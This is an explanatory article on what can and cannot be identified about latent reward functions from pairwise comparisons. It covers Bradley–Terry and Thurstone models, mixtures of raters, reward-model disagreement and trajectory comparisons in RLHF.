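# Identifiability of latent reward functions and the limits of learning them from pairwise comparisons

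## Comparisons, hidden rewards and the meaning of identifiability

A pairwise comparison is a judgment about which of two things is better. For example, a teacher picks the better of two handwriting samples, or a chatbot user chooses between two answers. In *Paired Comparisons*, the statistician Ralph Bradley (1982) described the method as a design for experiments that lack a natural measuring scale, such as tests of taste or smell.

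To explain the choices, analysts usually suppose that each option has an unobserved number, called its latent reward (economists call it utility), and that the option with the higher reward tends to be chosen. The theory of identifiability concerns how much of this reward could be learned from an unlimited number of comparisons. A fair amount can be learned when all the raters want the same thing, but much less when the comparisons come from people who want different things and nobody recorded who chose what.

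### From choices to a hidden number

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves. A judge who sees the same two handwriting specimens on two occasions may pick a different one each time. Thurstone supposed that a specimen produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In modern notation, option a has reward r(a), and the rater perceives r(a) plus a random error. Write d for the reward difference r(a) − r(b). If the errors are independent and normal, all with standard deviation s, then the difference between two errors has standard deviation √2·s, and

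P(a beats b) = Φ( d / (√2·s) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone ran this backwards. A specimen that wins 60% of its comparisons with another has a normal score of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.414 puts it 0.36 units above its rival, with s as the unit.

The Bradley–Terry model has the logistic function where Thurstone's has the normal one:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

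Under the Bradley–Terry formula, equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). One derivation in the paper starts from Thurstone's account of impressions. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its error is normal and Thurstone's formula follows. If it is the largest of them, the error has an extreme-value distribution and the Bradley–Terry formula follows. The function that turns a reward difference into a choice probability is called the link function. On real data, these two links usually give very similar fits.

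Either model is a strong restriction. Ten options make 45 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the Bradley–Terry model has to reproduce all 45 rates from nine free numbers, because adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. The model also makes odds multiply, so if a beats b at 3 to 2 and b beats c at 3 to 2, a must beat c at 9 to 4. No assignment of rewards fits a population in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each more than half the time.

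Developers of language models now use the Bradley–Terry formula on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a number, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry, and they train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Rating interfaces differ, and an early one for Claude had an eight-point scale, but Lambert remarks in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected response before training. Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It applies the same logistic formula to the language model's own log-probabilities, measured against those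 of the model before this training, and adjusts them directly on the pairs. A latent reward is still implicit in how far training has raised or lowered each response's probability.

### When the raters disagree

Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He needed a further assumption to apply it to a group, which he thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

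Bradley reports a small case of such a split, from his 1952 paper with Terry. Two judges tasted pork roasts from hogs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. Judge 1 chose the first diet once and the other two seven times each. Judge 2 chose them seven, five and three times. The combined totals are 8, 12 and 10, which looks like near-indifference. The test statistic for any difference between diets is about 1.1, which chance alone would exceed more than half the time. The statistic for disagreement between the judges is 8.5, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large between one and two times in a hundred. Thirty judgments is a small sample, but it shows the disagreement, which could not have been detected without a record of which judge made each choice.

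Comparisons that carry no record of which labels came from the same rater are anonymous. Preference data for chatbots commonly reach the reward model in that form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing identity a "hidden context": it affects the label, and the reward model never receives it. The standard description of such data is a mixture model. Raters fall into types, each type shares one latent reward function, and every label comes from a type drawn with fixed weights. The win rate, meaning the probability that one option is chosen over another across all raters and all noise, is then a weighted average of the types' choice probabilities, as in the formula that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give:

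P(a beats b) = w₁ / (1 + e^(−d₁)) + w₂ / (1 + e^(−d₂)) + …

with w₁ the first type's share of the population and d₁ its reward difference.

### Two populations with one win rate

Take two responses, a and b, and two populations of raters who all choose by the Bradley–Terry formula.

In population 1 every rater prefers a by 0.41 reward units. The win rate of a is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.41)) = 1 / 1.664 = 0.60.

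In population 2, 70% of raters prefer a by 1.77 and the other 30% prefer b by 5. Someone in the majority chooses a with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.77)) = 0.854. Someone in the minority does so with probability 1 / (1 + e^5) = 0.007. Together,

0.7 × 0.854 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.598 + 0.002 = 0.60.

The average reward difference, weighted by the types' shares, is +0.41 in population 1. In population 2 it is

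0.7 × 1.77 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.24 − 1.50 = −0.26.

So a has the higher average reward in one population and b in the other, and the win rate is 0.60 in both. (To three decimals the win rates are 0.601 and 0.600. That is rounding: with 0.406 in place of 0.41 they agree to four decimals, and since the logistic function passes through every value between 0 and 1, some single reward difference always matches a mixture exactly.)

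The problem arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. A rater who prefers b by 5 already chooses it 99.3% of the time. If the minority preferred b by 50 instead, the win rate would move by only a fifth of a percentage point, while the average reward difference would fall from −0.26 to −13.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information, but each of them still contributes only one click per comparison.

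### What it means for a quantity to be identifiable

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible dataset. Populations 1 and 2 are equivalent in this sense for anonymous comparisons of a and b, if we replace 0.41 with 0.406. A particular sequence of n independent labels, k of which favor a, has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the win rate. The populations differ in many other respects, but they have the same p, so they give every such sequence the same probability.

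A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007) states this definition for any function of a model's parameters, so one part of a model can be identifiable when the rest is not. It gives the example of a measurement whose mean is the difference between two unknown numbers. Enough measurements determine the difference but never either number, because adding the same amount to both leaves the mean unchanged. In the two-population example, the win rate is identifiable but the average reward difference is not.

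What can be identified depends as much on the assumptions as on the data. If an analyst assumes that all raters share one reward and choose by the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 0.60 implies a reward difference of 0.41, but labels on this one pair cannot test those assumptions. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) makes the same point about econometrics generally, that even a fully randomized experiment identifies something only given a model. Thurstone met this problem in 1927. In the most general form of his law of comparative judgment, each pair of specimens has its own correlation between errors, so every observed proportion adds an unknown and the problem has no solution. Once he assumed one correlation for all pairs, five specimens were enough, because they give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns.

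Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification. Comparison data call for three of them.

Point identifiability is the ordinary sense: the data, if unlimited, leave exactly one value.

A quantity is partially identifiable when the data rule out some of its values but leave more than one possible. Suppose the win rate of a is 0.60 and we want to know the share of raters, S, who really prefer a. Those who prefer a choose it at most every time, and those who prefer b choose a less than half the time, so the win rate cannot exceed S + (1 − S)/2. A win rate of 0.60 therefore requires S to be above 0.20, and any share from there up to 100% is possible. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) derives a similar range for lasting disagreement, which it measures by coding choices as +1 and −1 and taking the variance, across raters, of each rater's average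 choice. When every rater has a strict preference, a win rate of 0.60 is compatible with any lasting disagreement from 0 to 0.96. Its value is 0 in population 1 and about 0.60 in population 2.

The win rate constrains the average reward difference even less. Unless preference strength is bounded, a small minority with extreme preferences can move the average arbitrarily far, down if they favor b or up if they favor a, while small changes in everyone else's preferences keep the win rate at 0.60.

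A quantity is generically identifiable if it is identifiable for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a value drawn at random would almost surely miss. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) applies the idea to models in which each subject belongs to a hidden class and gives several answers. Two rater types with identical rewards are an exception, since 70/30 and 50/50 splits between them produce the same data. Nearly identical types also cause trouble in practice, because the data hardly distinguish one split from another. Dufour and Hsiao warn that being close to a failure of identification has much the same consequences as the failure itself. In every mixture, the data also cannot determine which group to call type 1, an ambiguity that *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) describes as inevitable but trivial.

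The example above is still not identifiable. With two types and one pair of responses, there are three unknowns (a share and two reward differences) but only one win rate to determine them, so identifiability fails at every parameter value, not just on a small exceptional set.

### Why more labels do not help

Estimation error, unlike non-identifiability, shrinks with more data. When the true win rate is 0.60, the observed share of choices for *a* is typically off by about 0.05 with a hundred labels, 0.005 with ten thousand and 0.0005 with a million. But the labels fit populations 1 and 2 equally well no matter how many are collected, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should still think so after a million labels. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, given two observationally equivalent models, any test based only on anonymous two-way choices is wrong at least half the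 time under one of them.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Suppose raters attend more closely to some pairs than to others, and also have default leanings unrelated to reward, so that the log-odds of choosing a over b equal attention × reward difference + default. Then every reward function fits every set of win rates, because the defaults can account for whatever the attention and reward terms do not. A larger neural network does not help, and with a Bayesian prior, the ranking of the explanations that fit comes only from the prior. Few people would believe that each pair has a separate default chosen to match the win rates, but ruling this out takes an assumption or another kind of data.

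### What someone might want to recover

How much any of this matters depends on what the comparisons are for. Someone who holds them might be after:

- A ranking of the responses, which is enough for picking the best of a fixed set. In a mixed population "best" already needs a criterion: in population 2, a wins more comparisons and b has the higher average reward.
- Reward differences. Reinforcement learning weighs a safe response against a gamble between a better one and a worse one, and for that the order is not enough; the sizes of the gain and the loss count.
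- Each type's reward, for a developer who would like to give the 70% and the 30% different answers.
- The types' shares, which separate a population divided down the middle from one with a small dissenting fringe.
- The average reward, the mean of the types' rewards weighted by their shares. A planner who wants to maximize total satisfaction needs this one, and needs a unit of reward that means the same for every rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic procedure working from anonymous comparisons alone can always get even the order of the averages right.

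## What one rater's comparisons can determine

Even if all the choices come from a single rater, or from raters who share one reward, and unlimited labels give the analyst the exact win rate of every judged pair, several things about the reward remain undetermined. Some of these ambiguities are far more harmful than others.

### An added constant for each prompt

Adding a constant to every reward leaves all win rates unchanged. Raters of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so this constant can differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write the ambiguity in *Helping or Herding?* as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y is the response and C can be any function of the prompt.

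Suppose a reward model gives 7 and 6 to two answers about tax law, and 2 and 1 to two answers about cooking. Scores of −3 and −4 for the tax answers would fit the comparisons equally well, so the higher tax scores are not evidence that the chatbot handles tax law better than cooking. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that only parameters that affect reward differences can be learned from comparisons. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and one feature is prompt length, that feature is the same for both responses and cancels, so no number of labels can determine its weight.

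The constant C(x) does not change the solution in ordinary training. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The solution gives response y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ). Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies this by the same factor, exp(C(x)/λ), for every response to the prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

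The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores causes problems when someone uses the level of a score. It affects both a rule that withholds every answer scoring below 0 and an average of scores over many prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or lowest of their scores, which is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by different constants. To address this, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls the sum toward zero.

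A penalty of this kind sets a convention and gives no information about which prompt got the better answers. Raters would have to compare answers to different prompts to provide that information. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, find no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt, though a preference between answers to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good tax tip, is harder to interpret.

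### The unit of reward

With a temperature τ, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)).

A win rate of 0.73 fits both a reward difference of 1 at temperature 1 and a difference of 10 at temperature 10. The usual formula sets the temperature τ to 1, so it measures reward in units of the noise in the rater's choices.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses another convention. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of several components and requires the weights to sum to one. Comparisons determine only each weight divided by the temperature. If those ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25 and the temperature 0.5. The data establish that the first component counts three times as much as the second, but the temperature of 0.5 depends on the convention.

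Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which response is best, or the choice between a sure response and a gamble. It does change how strongly a given penalty weight λ counts against the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Two raters' rewards may also be in different units, which matters if someone adds them together.

A temperature that varies from prompt to prompt is a bigger problem, because reward gaps on different prompts then have no common unit. If a rater knows cooking well and tax law badly, a win rate of 0.73 could reflect a small difference in quality that the rater judges reliably or a large one that the rater judges unreliably. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) works out when extra information fixes this. In its model, each comparison has a known margin m, in fixed reward units,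 and the data determine the score (d − m)/q, where d is the reward difference and q is the prompt's unknown noise scale. A single comparison never determines q, but comparisons among three responses to the same prompt can. If every margin is 1, adding the scores for a against b and b against c, then subtracting the score for a against c, cancels the reward differences and leaves −1/q, which gives q. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the margins would cancel too, and q would remain unknown.

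Noise could also differ between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a mean reward and a spread, with a normal link, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the mean and spread functions. It therefore adds two absolute thresholds, which supply the zero and the unit that comparisons lack. For example, if a response clears a threshold at 0 in 84% of judgments and a threshold at 1 in 50%, its mean and spread must both be 1.

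### The link function

Suppose response a beats b in 99% of comparisons, b beats c in 60%, and nobody has compared a with c. Here is what two links make of those rates:

| Link | Gap from a to b | Gap from b to c | Ratio of the gaps | Predicted win rate of a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.595 | 0.405 | 11.3 | 99.3% |
| Normal | 2.326 | 0.253 | 9.2 | 99.5% |

The two links have different units, so only the ratio of the reward gaps is comparable between them, and that ratio can determine which policy is better. Suppose one policy always produces b, and another produces a 9% of the time and c otherwise. Under the logistic link, the second policy is better by 0.09 × 4.595 − 0.91 × 0.405 = 0.045. Under the normal link, it is worse by 0.021. Comparing a with c would in principle help tell the links apart, but their predicted win rates for that pair are so close that separating them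 by two standard errors would take roughly nine thousand labels, even with the other two win rates known exactly.

The choice of link function can even change the order of two responses that a rater has compared only indirectly. Suppose a beats b in 99% of comparisons, e beats b in 90%, and f beats e in 90%. The logistic link places a 4.595 above b and f 4.394 above b, so a ranks higher. With the normal link, the differences are 2.326 and 2.563, so f ranks higher.

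*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) examines how far comparisons can distinguish between models built like Thurstone's, with independent errors that share one distribution, which need not be normal. Two such models make the same pairwise predictions exactly when the difference between two errors has the same distribution in both, up to a change of scale.

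The proof uses the fact that, in every such model, the win rates of a over b and of b over c determine the win rate of a over c. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies the two odds, and Thurstone's model adds the two normal scores. If two models combine win rates by the same rule, the function f that converts one model's reward differences into the other's must satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous solutions are multiples of x, so the two links can differ only in their unit.

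So the logistic and normal links are distinguishable in principle, but the theorem compares the two models' predictions over all possible rewards. Three options give only one check on the link, and many links pass it. Learning the link requires many options, with win rates spread over the whole range.

Even a known link does not always determine the noise distribution. A normal link implies normal errors, by a theorem Harald Cramér proved in 1936. Extreme-value errors produce a logistic link, but Yellott points to another distribution that produces it too. Choices among three options rule out alternative error distributions for the logistic link, but not for every model. In *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), Yellott constructed two error distributions that no three-option experiment can tell apart, refuting his own conjecture from the year before. This ambiguity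 matters less to someone who only wants rewards, since models with the same link give the same reward differences.

A larger problem with the argument is that it assumes choices depend on reward *differences*. Hamilton and colleagues give a derivation in which each option's impression follows an exponential distribution with mean π, and a then beats b with probability π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)). These are exactly the Bradley–Terry win rates, with π in place of e^r, so a developer cannot determine from comparisons of any pair whether to maximize r or π. In the example above, the values of π are in the ratio 148.5 to 1.5 to 1, which makes the gap from a to b 294 times the gap from b to c, compared with 11.3 times under r.

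Analysts can also estimate the link. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the ratings and fitting a curve that can take any shape that never falls. This improved predictions on some football, baseball and tennis data. The fitted curve may have a flat stretch at 0.5, which gives some pairs of players with different ratings exactly even odds. Yamasaki therefore ranks players by their average predicted win rate instead of their ratings.

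### Which options the comparisons connect

A rater's comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each option and a line between any two options the rater has compared. The graph is connected if a path leads from every dot to every other. Fang and colleagues state that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates determine all the rewards if the graph is connected and a convention, such as a total of zero, fixes the additive constant. If the graph falls into two pieces, each piece has its own free constant, so an option in one can't be ranked against an option in the other from the data. The constant C(x) is an example, because responses to different prompts lie in separate pieces.

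A finite dataset has to meet a stricter condition, which goes back to Zermelo and was proved by Lester Ford in 1957. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other group. Otherwise, no finite reward values maximize the probability of the data. Suppose a has beaten b in all ten of their comparisons. The probability of that result is 0.62 if the reward difference is 3, 0.94 if it is 5, and 0.9995 if it is 10. The probability keeps rising as the difference grows, so the estimated difference diverges to infinity.

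When a wins every comparison with b, the maximum-likelihood estimate of their reward difference is infinite. More labels usually fix this, because b will eventually win if the true difference is finite and the choices are noisy. Until then, analysts get a finite estimate by adding a penalty on large rewards or a Bayesian prior, and the estimate depends on the strength of that penalty or prior. The data support only a lower bound on the difference. Ten straight wins make a difference near zero implausible but hardly distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 10.

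### Reward models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Most preference datasets for language models fall far short of these conditions. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. Each response has then either won all its comparisons or lost them all, and the graph consists of isolated pairs, so a separate reward for each response cannot be estimated.

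A neural reward model avoids this problem by computing the reward from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the classical results concern a fixed set of items with separate rewards, whereas RLHF estimates the parameters of a shared function. Identifiability then depends on how the compared responses differ. According to *The Missing Coefficients*, a reward that is a weighted sum of features is identifiable if the differences between compared responses span the feature space. If both responses in every training pair are equally polite, the comparisons fit equally well with any weight on politeness, including one that gives rudeness a large bonus.

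Neural networks are far more flexible than a weighted sum. Two networks can give the same reward difference for every pair the raters could have seen, yet score a kind of response that never appeared in those pairs differently. Those scores then depend on the architecture, starting weights and details of training. Reinforcement learning makes this a serious problem because it pushes the language model toward responses that score unusually well and may be unlike those in the data.

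In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. This held for summaries and for chatbot answers, at all three sizes.

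Picking a different winner from 16 similar outputs may not be a serious mistake, and some of the disagreement is ordinary estimation error from finite data. But reward models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen outputs significantly lower scores than the model that chose them did, and the gap remained with larger models. Reinforcement learning on the summaries reduced the agreement further.

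Later work found similar disagreement among newer models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models from Google's Gemma-2B on the same data with the same settings, and got widely different scores for one correct answer about who created Superman. This spread is weak evidence by itself, since an added constant could produce it, but such a constant would not change benchmark accuracy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports variation across five seeds of about 0.011 on RewardBench 2 overall, but 0.072 in one category, where the preference differences are subtle.

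*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case, because it uses rankings within a prompt, which stay the same if a constant is added to the rewards or their unit is changed. Christian and colleagues scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of starting model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words. The researchers traced the same leaning to the original language models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on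 identical data. So the starting model partly determined the rankings that the comparisons left open.

### When the choices carry no noise

We can infer the relative sizes of reward gaps from win rates only because the rater sometimes chooses the worse response. A win rate of 0.60 then implies a smaller gap than one of 0.90. A perfectly consistent rater always picks the better response, however small its advantage, so the comparisons determine only the order of the rewards. For three responses, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would fit as well as rewards of 100, 2 and 1.

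Ranking the answers to a prompt is enough to pick the best one, and Sun and colleagues argue that a developer often needs nothing more. A ranking is enough as long as the developer chooses an answer for each prompt separately.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study what happens when it does not. Reinforcement learning has succeeded on tasks with automatic checks, such as code that must pass tests, and they ask whether enough human comparisons could do the same for tasks that only people can judge, such as planning a trip. They assume that a language model leaves pretraining with a fixed set of strategies for answering, and that further training only teaches it which strategy to use for which queries. The model has too few internal representations to treat every query separately, so one strategy must serve many queries, and its quality is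 its average utility over those queries. They also assume an ideal rater, so the developer can learn without error, for any query and as often as needed, which of any two strategies gives the better answer.

In an example with the same structure as theirs, the model cannot tell three queries apart. Strategy A earns 1, 1 and 0 on them, B earns 0, 0 and 1, and C earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. C has the highest total, 2.3 against 2 for A and 1 for B, although it is not the best on any query. Now suppose C earns 0.1 on each query instead. It still comes second on every query, so every comparison has the same result as before, but its total is 0.3, the lowest of the three. A developer with perfect comparisons on all three queries cannot know which case holds. A method that chooses the strategy with the highest average win rate chooses A in both cases.

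The main theorem shows that this can happen to any pretrained model with any training method that uses only such comparisons. For each combination, there is a utility function for which the best achievable result exceeds the actual one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof sorts the queries into groups that look nearly alike however the model routes them, then picks utilities under which each group needs a different strategy. This is a worst-case result, so typical tasks may lose less.

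Realistic raters are noisy, and their noise reveals the size of a preference if the link between utilities and choice probabilities is known. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because noise may not track strength of preference consistently and a developer would have to know the relationship in advance. They also prove that when raters choose a over b with probability u(a)/(u(a) + u(b)), where u is the utility itself, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

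When win rates determine only the ratio of two utilities on each query, each query's utilities have a free multiplier, which averaging over queries does not cancel. Suppose A is twice as good as B on one query and a third as good on another. Utilities of 0.9 for A and 0.45 for B on the first query, with 0.1 and 0.3 on the second, give A the higher total, 1.0 to 0.75. Utilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on the first, with 0.3 and 0.9 on the second, fit the same win rates but give B the higher total, 1.0 to 0.5. If choices instead depend on utility differences through a known logistic link, each query has a free constant that adds equally to both totals, so it does not affect which is higher.

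Zhao and colleagues connect this to backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and revise its reasoning. Like strategy C, backtracking may help on average and still lose most direct comparisons, because it makes an answer longer even when the first attempt was right. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the test left out cases where backtracking corrects a wrong answer and would be preferred. It therefore shows how raters could penalize backtracking, but doesn't measure how much a full dataset would penalize it.

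Even a little information about magnitudes helps a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier voting result showing that the loss stays within a constant factor when the number of numerical ratings is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They also suggest telling raters to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better, which suits tasks where answers either succeed or fail.

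The practical weight of each ambiguity depends on whether it can change which response is best:

| What stays open | Does it change the best response? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | No, but scores on different prompts are not comparable | A convention, such as a total of zero on each prompt; learning real differences takes comparisons across prompts |
| The scale | No, but it changes how strongly a training penalty binds | A fixed temperature, the same on every prompt |
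| The link function | Only among responses compared indirectly; it can also change the choice between a sure response and a gamble | A known link acting on reward differences |
| Groups of options that no comparison connects | Yes, if the choice spans two groups | Comparisons between the groups, or a reward computed from shared features |
| The size of an undefeated option's lead | No, among the options it has beaten | Noisy choices and more labels, or a prior that bounds rewards |
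| Rewards for kinds of response outside the data | Yes | An assumption about how reward depends on the text, with training pairs that vary every relevant feature |
| Everything but the order, when choices are noiseless | Not for a single prompt; yes when one strategy must serve many | Some numerical ratings, or noise with a known link |

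## Comparing sequences of actions and assuming how raters choose

So far each option has been a single thing with a single reward. But raters often compare sequences of actions, such as two short clips of a simulated robot or two attempts by a software agent to repair a program. They give one verdict per pair, while the analyst wants a reward for every step so that a machine can act well in situations the comparisons didn't cover. Many different step-by-step rewards produce the same verdicts. It is also unclear whether raters judge a sequence by its results or by the quality of the decisions in it.

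### States, actions and return

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, such as a van's position on a map. The agent takes an action, such as driving north, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly at random. A reward function R assigns a number to each of these transitions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

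The return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards. Each reward is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps ahead it occurs and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. A trajectory begins in a starting state and is not cut short, and a segment is any contiguous part of a trajectory.

The usual account of choice is the Bradley–Terry model with the return of a segment in place of the reward of a response.

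### Changes to a reward that leave the data unchanged

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of data cannot detect. The most important one is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a credit Φ(s), set to zero once the task has ended, and replaces the reward of moving from s to s′ by action a with

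R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent gains γΦ of the state it enters and loses Φ of the state it leaves. Over n steps, the terms for the states in between cancel, so the return changes only by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). For a whole trajectory, only −Φ(first state) remains. The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and the differences in return between policies do not change.

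Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering coffee, with γ = 1. A second reward function also adds 4 when the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts 4 when it leaves. A complete trip that starts outside the kitchen receives 10 under both functions, so comparing complete trips cannot establish whether people value having the robot in the kitchen. Comparing partial clips can establish this, because a clip that stops in the kitchen receives 0 under the first function and 4 under the second.

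With logistic noise and unlimited data, comparisons of segments of any length determine the reward function almost completely. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero by definition. If the rater prefers the step with probability P, the step's reward must be ln(P/(1 − P)), in units of the rater's noise. The empty segment provides a fixed zero point, which comparisons of single responses lack. Experiments rarely include such a reference point. They usually pair segments of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns by the same amount and leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

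When a perfectly consistent rater compares single responses, the choices reveal only their order. Comparing sequences can reveal more, because a sequence's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. One environment in the paper has a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once ties with taking the other one twice. Changing the rewards preserves this tie only if both are multiplied by the same factor, so the choices determine their ratio. In another environment, one step earns a reward and every later step earns nothing, so any positive value for that reward fits the choices.

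| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays open in the reward |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal credit for all starting states; rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments of any length | The unit and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
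| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | The unit, plus everything in the first row |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping; any change that preserves each action's average reward |
| Demonstrations by an expert who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Two rewards that fit the data equally well cause trouble only if they lead to different results in use. Skalse and colleagues therefore say that a data source suffices for a purpose if all the rewards that fit its data equally well give the same result for that purpose. For finding an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, every source in the table suffices except noiseless comparisons of segments. Those can fail because they show only which segment is better, while the value of a gamble also depends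 on the sizes of its possible rewards.

A change of environment causes more problems for rewards learned from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 0 have the same average as rewards of +10 and −10, so an expert would behave the same under both. If x becomes 90% likely in the new environment, the action is worth 0 under the first pair and 8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the demonstrations can give actions any average value.

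Segment comparisons avoid this problem because the rater sees whether x or y happened. But they don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible before and are possible now. Potential shaping remains harmless because it preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities.

These results all require the assumed account of choice to be true, which Skalse and colleagues list as a limitation.

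### Reward collected or distance from the best behavior

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that raters judge a segment by its partial return, the reward collected within it. For example, a van in a corridor is four cells from its destination and receives a reward of −1 per move. In segment A it drives two cells toward the destination, and in segment B two cells away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual account predicts that raters will pick each one half the time, but most people would surely pick A.

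Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best behavior. Write V*(s) for the expected return from state s under an optimal policy. When actions have certain outcomes and γ = 1,

regret = V*(first state) − (rewards in the segment + V*(last state)).

In the corridor, V* is −4 at the start, −2 where A ends and −6 where B ends. The regret of A is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the regret of B is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. This model uses negative regret where the other model uses return, so it predicts that raters choose A 1/(1 + e^(−4)) ≈ 98% of the time.

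When outcomes are random, regret is the sum over steps of the gap between the expected return of the best action and that of the action taken. Regret therefore doesn't depend on luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket at a bad price has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

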